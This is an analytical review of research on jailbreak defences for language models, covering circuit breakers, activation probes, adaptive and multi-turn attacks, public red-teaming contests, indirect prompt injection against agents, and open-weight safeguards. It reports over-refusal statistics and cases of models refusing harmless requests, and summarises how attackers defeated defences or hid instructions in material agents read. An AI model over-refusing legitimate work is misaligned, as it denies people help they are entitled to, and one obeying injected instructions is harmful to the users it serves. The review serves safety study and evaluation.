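A model can look more robust by refusing more requests of every kind. To check for this, Zou and colleagues tested models on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With circuit breakers, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

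The research group Confirm Labs found a much larger increase in refusals in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024). On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts written to sound suspicious, refusals rose from 4% for ordinary Llama-3 to 38.5% with circuit breakers. The group also repeated the WildChat test and got figures close to those in the circuit breakers paper, so the two results are compatible. In the discussion that followed, one of the critics suggested that the model had become more sensitive to alarming words and paid less attention to the whole request. It refused to help someone with Covid who asked how to get treatment "without breaking the law". Another participant replied that refusing oddly worded prompts matters little. That may be true for a general chatbot, but people with good reasons to ask about crime, drugs or illness would be refused far more often than WildChat's average user.

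### Images, agents and probes

In a model that takes images as well as text, the same training cut compliance with harmful requests from 91.0% to 14.3% under a white-box attack on the image. With a written safety instruction instead, compliance was 96.2%. The defence does not address the older problem of adversarial images that make a classifier mislabel a picture. The team also tested the training on AI agents asked to take harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. When the researchers forced the model to begin with a tool call, the training cut compliance from 82% to 14%, with no loss on a benchmark of ordinary tool use.

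A simpler alternative is to leave the model unchanged and monitor its activations. The team trained harmfulness probes, which read the activations at each token and stop the answer if any token looks harmful. They set the threshold so that the probes wrongly refused requests about as often as the rerouted models did. Over five test conditions on Llama-3, average attack success was 32.6% with no defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. An early critic had expected a good probe to match rerouting and conceded that it had not. On Mistral, though, the gap between probing and rerouting was small (14.3% against 11.2%), and the neural probe beat rerouting on two of the five conditions. The team acknowledged that the probes also had an easier test, because none of the attacks was designed to fool them.

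The paper's most striking results came from Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 from Zou's company, Gray Swan. Its attack success rate was 0.0% in every test except the embedding attack, where it was 7.9%, and it scored higher than ordinary Llama-3 on the capability tests. Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations, so we can't tell from these results how much circuit breakers contributed.

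### Attacks aimed at the defence

The attacks in Zou's table were general-purpose. A harder test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs around it.

Schwinn and Geisler raised the success rate of the embedding attack to 100% on both models, from the 15.7% and 9.6% reported in the circuit breakers paper. The attack needs direct access to a model's internals, and they called the threat unrealistic for closed commercial models. They also said the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers. The result still matters for the paper's argument, because Zou and colleagues had presented this kind of attack as a stand-in for the worst an attacker could do.

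The measured size of this weakness depends partly on which judge scores the answers. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ran their own embedding attacks on the published Llama-3 model. The success rate was 90% according to HarmBench's judge and 29% according to a second judge, StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues think HarmBench's judge tends to count an answer as harmful because of its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. This affects circuit breakers more than most defences because they often produce nonsense.

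Confirm Labs found the Llama-3 model highly vulnerable to another white-box attack, and moderately vulnerable to a small change in the attacks the paper used. A commenter objected that the second finding rested on a single example. One of the critics replied that it had taken only four tries, but still called the paper "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

The broadest challenge came from Nasr and colleagues, who tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers with large computing budgets and reached 100% success against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They checked their successful attacks by hand, so lenient grading is unlikely to explain the figure. Their account of why the defence failed is less convincing. They grouped it with methods that train on existing attacks, but the circuit breaker set consists of harmful text rather than attacks, and *JPU* (2026), which proposes a newer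 defence, classes circuit breakers as a method that works on representations. Nasr and colleagues also chose not to study how much effort a break takes, so their result leaves open how much harder circuit breakers make each attack. A defence that everyone can eventually beat may still be worth having if it makes attacks much harder.

Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last author, had defended it on similar grounds in an online exchange soon after it appeared. Posting as Dan H, he wrote that the team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week, that experienced jailbreakers it invited had struggled, and that the paper never said jailbreaks were "solved once and for all". He thought a defence that held out for more than a day would be a tremendous advance. His position is more modest than the paper's abstract, which describes preventing harmful outputs even under "powerful unseen attacks".

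### Conversations and the central premise

Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to hold whole conversations with defended models. On all four defences, the red-teamers succeeded more often than any of six automated attacks. They succeeded on 70.4% of 240 harmful requests against Cygnet, and somewhat less often against the model with circuit breakers alone, although it had looked weaker than Cygnet in automated tests. A successful attack on the model with circuit breakers alone took 14 minutes on average. Li and colleagues warned against comparing human and automated rates directly, since up to three people worked on each request. The study doesn't strictly contradict Zou and colleagues'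 claim, but people normally use chatbots in conversation, so the claim leaves out a large part of what a defence has to handle.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), examines why multi-turn attacks work against circuit breakers. Their automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit breaker model and 64.2% against ordinary Llama-3. They then used a probe to measure how harmful the model's internal representations of the final answer looked in five successful conversations. The probe marked many of the answer's tokens as harmful when the answer followed a direct harmful request, but far fewer when the same words followed the full conversation. In the full conversation, the representations mostly fell among those of harmless examples.

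This is evidence against the premise that a harmful answer has the same representation however an attacker obtains it. If the model's internal state depends on the earlier conversation, training on short harmful exchanges will not cover the states that arise in longer ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues cautioned that their probe, trained on single-turn text, might have picked up some other difference between single-turn and multi-turn input. They also studied only one family of multi-turn attack.

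### Successors

Independent tests support the narrower claim that circuit breakers reduce the success of standard attacks with little compute and little loss of general ability. Simko and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 2.86% of requests with circuit breakers and 31.25% without, and that scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, found that the method significantly lowers success rates for most attacks but doesn't bring them to zero. The broader claims, that the method works regardless of the attack and removes the model's ability to produce harmful output, have not held up.

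Later researchers have tried to fix the loss function. Simko and colleagues pointed out that it pushes harmful representations away from their old positions but doesn't gather them together or keep them apart from harmless ones. RepBend, a 2025 successor, also gathers the harmful representations together. In Simko's tests, it did about as well as circuit breakers against GCG, but the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 75% to 49%. Simko's own method both gathers harmful representations together and keeps them apart from harmless ones, and it cut GCG's success rate to zero with little loss of ability.

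The best defence in the *SoK* comparison was Hidden State Guard, which monitors a model's internal states and reduced the success of nine of eleven attacks to nearly zero. It is more like the harmfulness probes that Zou's team had tried as an alternative to rerouting than like rerouting itself. Adversarial training has also returned, and Simko's team got its lowest embedding-attack score by generating attacks on the model's representations during training. That score was 5% on the StrongREJECT judge, compared with 29% for circuit breakers.

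## Which AI systems can be made secure: public competitions and open weights

In an April 2025 essay, *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?*, Zou and Jason Hausenloy argued that companies can make closed models "meaningfully secure". A closed model runs on its owner's servers, and users can only send it inputs and read the replies. They thought comparable security "may be fundamentally impossible" for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. They also wrote that perfect robustness might be impossible for any system.

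Zou and Hausenloy based their case for closed models on layered safeguards. A company can screen what users send, monitor the model's internal activity and check each answer before it goes out, so an attack that gets past one safeguard may fail at the next. One of their two main examples was Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic builds from a written list of forbidden kinds of content. By Anthropic's figures, these cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. After five days, four people had got past all eight levels, one of them with a jailbreak that needed no changes from question to question. Zou and Hausenloy concluded that such filters stop casual attackers but not skilled and determined ones. They never said how much security counts as "meaningful", so it is hard to know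 what result would count against their claim.

The owner of a closed model can also notice an attacker and close their account. Someone with a downloaded copy can attack it for as long as they like, remove its safeguards, or train it to be even more dangerous than it is without them. Zou and Hausenloy pointed out that researchers had stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama-2 for $200 while preserving its abilities.

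They also thought that open models undermine the security of closed ones. Attackers can develop jailbreaks on open models and then use them on closed ones, as Zou's team did with Vicuna, and anyone refused by a closed model can ask an open one instead. If they are right, securing closed models prevents harm only where no open model is capable enough to help cause it.

### The case for open weights

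Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta released the Llama models, argued for open models in a well-known public letter in July 2024. He wrote that developers need models they can adapt and run themselves, without depending on one supplier or handing over their data. He also thought open models would be safer, because many outsiders could examine them and large institutions with more computing power could hold off small attackers if everyone had similar models. The same year, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that existing research was not good enough to estimate this risk.

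In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, including Zou, credited open weights with lowering costs for users and enabling academic research on safety and security. Zou's career is evidence for the research benefit, since his three best-known papers all needed models whose internals he could see.

These arguments are all compatible with the fact that users can strip out safeguards. The dispute is over how much that matters, which depends on what the model can do. Stripping them out mattered less for Llama-2 than it would for a model that gives real help with a cyberattack.

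### The 2024 championship

Gray Swan has been testing models in public since September 2024, when it opened the Arena, an online platform where people compete for prize money by breaking AI models whose names are hidden. According to Zou and Hausenloy, participants in a contest that year attacked 25 open and closed models with requests for help with violence, other crimes and extremist content, and broke all but two. Those two, cygnet-bulwark and cygnet-knox, were Gray Swan's own prototypes, which used circuit breakers among other defences. Fredrikson told Kahn that in the Arena's first competition, participants often broke Chinese open models within minutes. He said models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever red-teamers could usually break them within about a day.

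Gray Swan both ran the contest and built the winners, so it was reporting its own success. A model counted as broken only if a participant got it to comply with every target request, so one that complied with all but one would have survived. Even the Cygnet model that complied with most requests in the 2024 study of multi-turn jailbreaks could have counted as unbroken in the Arena. Zou and Hausenloy also did not report how often the two prototypes refused harmless requests.

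### From chatbots to agents

An AI agent acts through tools such as email, web browsers and payment systems, so a successful attack can do more than produce harmful text. Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) built a benchmark for this risk called *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). It has 110 plainly malicious tasks in 11 categories. In one task, the agent must find someone who forges passports and place an order. All the tools are simulated. An agent scores by completing the steps of a task, because some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but make its output too incoherent to be useful.

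Many models attempted harmful tasks without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and GPT-4o mini refused 22%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%, but a single jailbreak template, written for chatbots and slightly adapted, cut that to 16.7%. On the tasks it then attempted, Claude scored 81.9%, almost the same as on harmless versions of them. Llama-3.1 405B, which has open weights, had the highest refusal rate without a jailbreak, at 88.3%.

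*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), with Zou as first author, describes a much larger test that followed in spring 2025. Over a month, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute. In each of the 44 scenarios, an agent had a job and some rules to follow. For example, an agent working as a medical clerk must never disclose another patient's records, and one selling drugs must not charge more for insulin than the law allows. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts from the government institutes settled appeals.

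Some attacks came directly from the user. Others were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a log file. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Type of violation | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0 | not tested |
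| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 |

These rates count successes per user session. The overall rate per attempt was much lower, at 3.4% (about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). Even so, participants got every model to break its rules on every target behaviour. Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, and their victim is usually an honest user who never sees the hidden text.

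Zou's team then replayed 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within ten tries. The team had picked attacks that had already worked on some model, so the result shows what an attacker with a good collection could do and is little guide to how a beginner would fare. A model's size, general ability and reasoning time made little consistent difference to its robustness. GPT-4.5, which the team described as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to break.

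*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which Zou also co-authored, describes a contest that made the attacker's task harder. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses.

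The team let participants read the conversation in advance, and participants knew exactly which action to trigger. Few real attackers have these advantages, so the rates are an upper bound on what one message can do. But an agent may read thousands of outside documents a day, so even a 0.5% rate is serious.

The same study weakens the argument that open models are useful for practising attacks. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attackers seem to learn little about a strong model by practising on a weak one. But participants could only send text, so the study doesn't test what attackers could learn from an open model's weights, which GCG uses.

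Dziemian and colleagues concluded that training alone will not be enough. They recommended limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text from influencing which actions they take. A business that runs an open-weight model can add these protections too. The operator wants safeguards against prompt injection to work, so it matters much less that the operator could remove them. Zou and Hausenloy's contrast between open and closed models is strongest when the person holding the weights intends harm.

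### Results at the end of 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of new models' results on the company's tests, held reports on 78 models in early December 2026. In an Arena contest that November, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from a family that Nvidia releases with open weights, with 11.4% succeeding. On a separate benchmark of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chances were 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Neon.

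If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 230 attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra and after six on Nemotron. Real attackers learn as they go, so the true numbers will differ, but the gap matters because a company that monitors its accounts has a fair chance of stopping someone before the 230th suspicious message. Contests leave out this safeguard, since Gray Swan invites the attacks, so they probably understate the security of a monitored service. They support the essay's claim that closed models can be "meaningfully secure" if that means a break usually takes skill or persistence, but not if it means breaks will be rare among hundreds of millions of users.

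In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena for agents. Its first contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections. Fredrikson told Kahn that AI companies had made their models substantially more robust since 2024. He also said that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Because the tasks and the attackers have changed, break rates from different years are not directly comparable.

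### Gray Swan's commercial interest

Gray Swan sells automated attack testing, red teaming and protective software to AI developers and other businesses. Its leadership page lists Fredrikson, Kolter and two others but not Zou, although the March 2026 paper lists him as affiliated with the company. According to Kahn, Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release. It also runs private arenas for AI companies, where vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that have no guardrails.

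Gray Swan benefits if customers believe that AI systems are easy to attack and that added layers can protect them. Zou and Hausenloy argued for a similar view in their essay, where they disclosed that one of them co-founded Gray Swan. The company also tests the products of firms that pay it, and its tracker now includes results for a Cygnet version of Nemotron, so it evaluates its own work alongside other people's.

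Some features of the contests reduce the worry. Participants don't know which model they are attacking, government staff settled appeals in 2025, and that year's results showed every sponsor's models failing. The tracker is harder to check because Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data. This is sensible, but it means readers have to trust the company's scoring.

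### Can safeguards survive in an open-weight model?

Zou has co-written several papers on the problem that he and Hausenloy thought might have no solution. One approach is to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that it cannot reveal that knowledge when jailbroken. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are closely related to dangerous knowledge but do not contain it. The released set has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). A model that does badly on them probably lacks the background to help build a weapon, though it may be unable to help even if it does well.

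The team also introduced an unlearning method, first called CUT and later RMU. It came before circuit breakers and has a similar two-part loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| h'(x_f) - \left( h(x_f) + c\,u \right) \right\|^2 + \alpha \left\| h'(x_r) - h(x_r) \right\|^2$$

Here *h* is the original model's representation and *h′* the retrained model's. The first term pushes the representation of text on a dangerous subject, *x_f*, a distance set by *c* along a direction *u*. The second holds the representation of ordinary text, *x_r*, in place, and α sets the balance between the two terms. In the first version, *u* came from representation engineering. The team told the model that it was a novice at some subject, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The later version used a random direction instead.

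The method cut the open model Yi-34B's accuracy on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9% (guessing gives 25%). Its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. In a small test, GCG got the original model to reveal an answer in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the retrained one after 2,500. The method also removed much introductory virology and computer security knowledge along with the dangerous material. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledged that fine-tuning an open model can restore the knowledge.

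Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the fine-tuning fail. During training, their method, TAR, simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, measures how well the safeguard survived, and adjusts the starting weights so that the safeguard survives better next time. The team first tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack. Training it to stay as uncertain as possible about dangerous text worked throughout the simulated attack.

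After a range of fine-tuning attacks, a version of Llama-3-8B with TAR averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, against 64.9% with RMU and 70.5% with no protection. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over three subject areas. It was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, 72.5% on ordinary Llama-3 and 84.8% on Llama-3 with circuit breakers, so Zou's best-known defence gave no protection here. Some kinds of fine-tuning still defeated TAR, and Xiangyu Qi and colleagues warned later in 2024 that tests of such safeguards can easily make them look more durable than they are.

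A third approach is to keep a model from learning harmful patterns, which addresses Kolter's complaint that refusal training only covers them up. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), again including Zou, scored web text for harmfulness before training on it. They rewrote much of the harmful material with explanations and context, and turned some of the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag that the finished model then steers away from. These steps cut the attack success rate on a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%, with a modest rise in wrongful refusals. The paper's fine-tuning test used harmless data, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if someone fine-tuned the model to undo its safeguards.

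This research cannot show that it is "fundamentally impossible" to secure a model once an attacker has its weights. TAR is evidence that a safeguard can make tampering harder, though it noticeably reduces the model's ability. But Tamirisa and colleagues do not consider attackers willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since such attackers could train an unprotected model anyway. All three papers are consistent with Zou and Hausenloy's weaker claim that no engineering has yet fully secured a model whose weights an attacker has.

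### Open and closed models compared in 2026

The clearest recent comparison comes from Scale AI, which also sells red teaming. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) gave six models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model produced a usable, harmful answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16%, and the two best for under 1%. In Dziemian's contest, too, the open models were generally less secure than Claude and GPT, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, did worst. Dziemian and colleagues attributed such differences mainly to how each developer trains its models.

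All these figures describe models as their developers released them, so they measure how much effort developers put into safeguards. Zou and Hausenloy's argument is about what happens once someone removes those safeguards. For a user willing to modify the model, 44% is closer to a minimum.

Oathout and colleagues agreed with Zou and Hausenloy that attackers turned away by a closed model will go to a more permissive one, but they drew a different lesson. They argued that most people who ask an AI model for security help are developers, students and defenders. A closed model that refuses to explain how a port scanner works denies these users help that attackers will get elsewhere.
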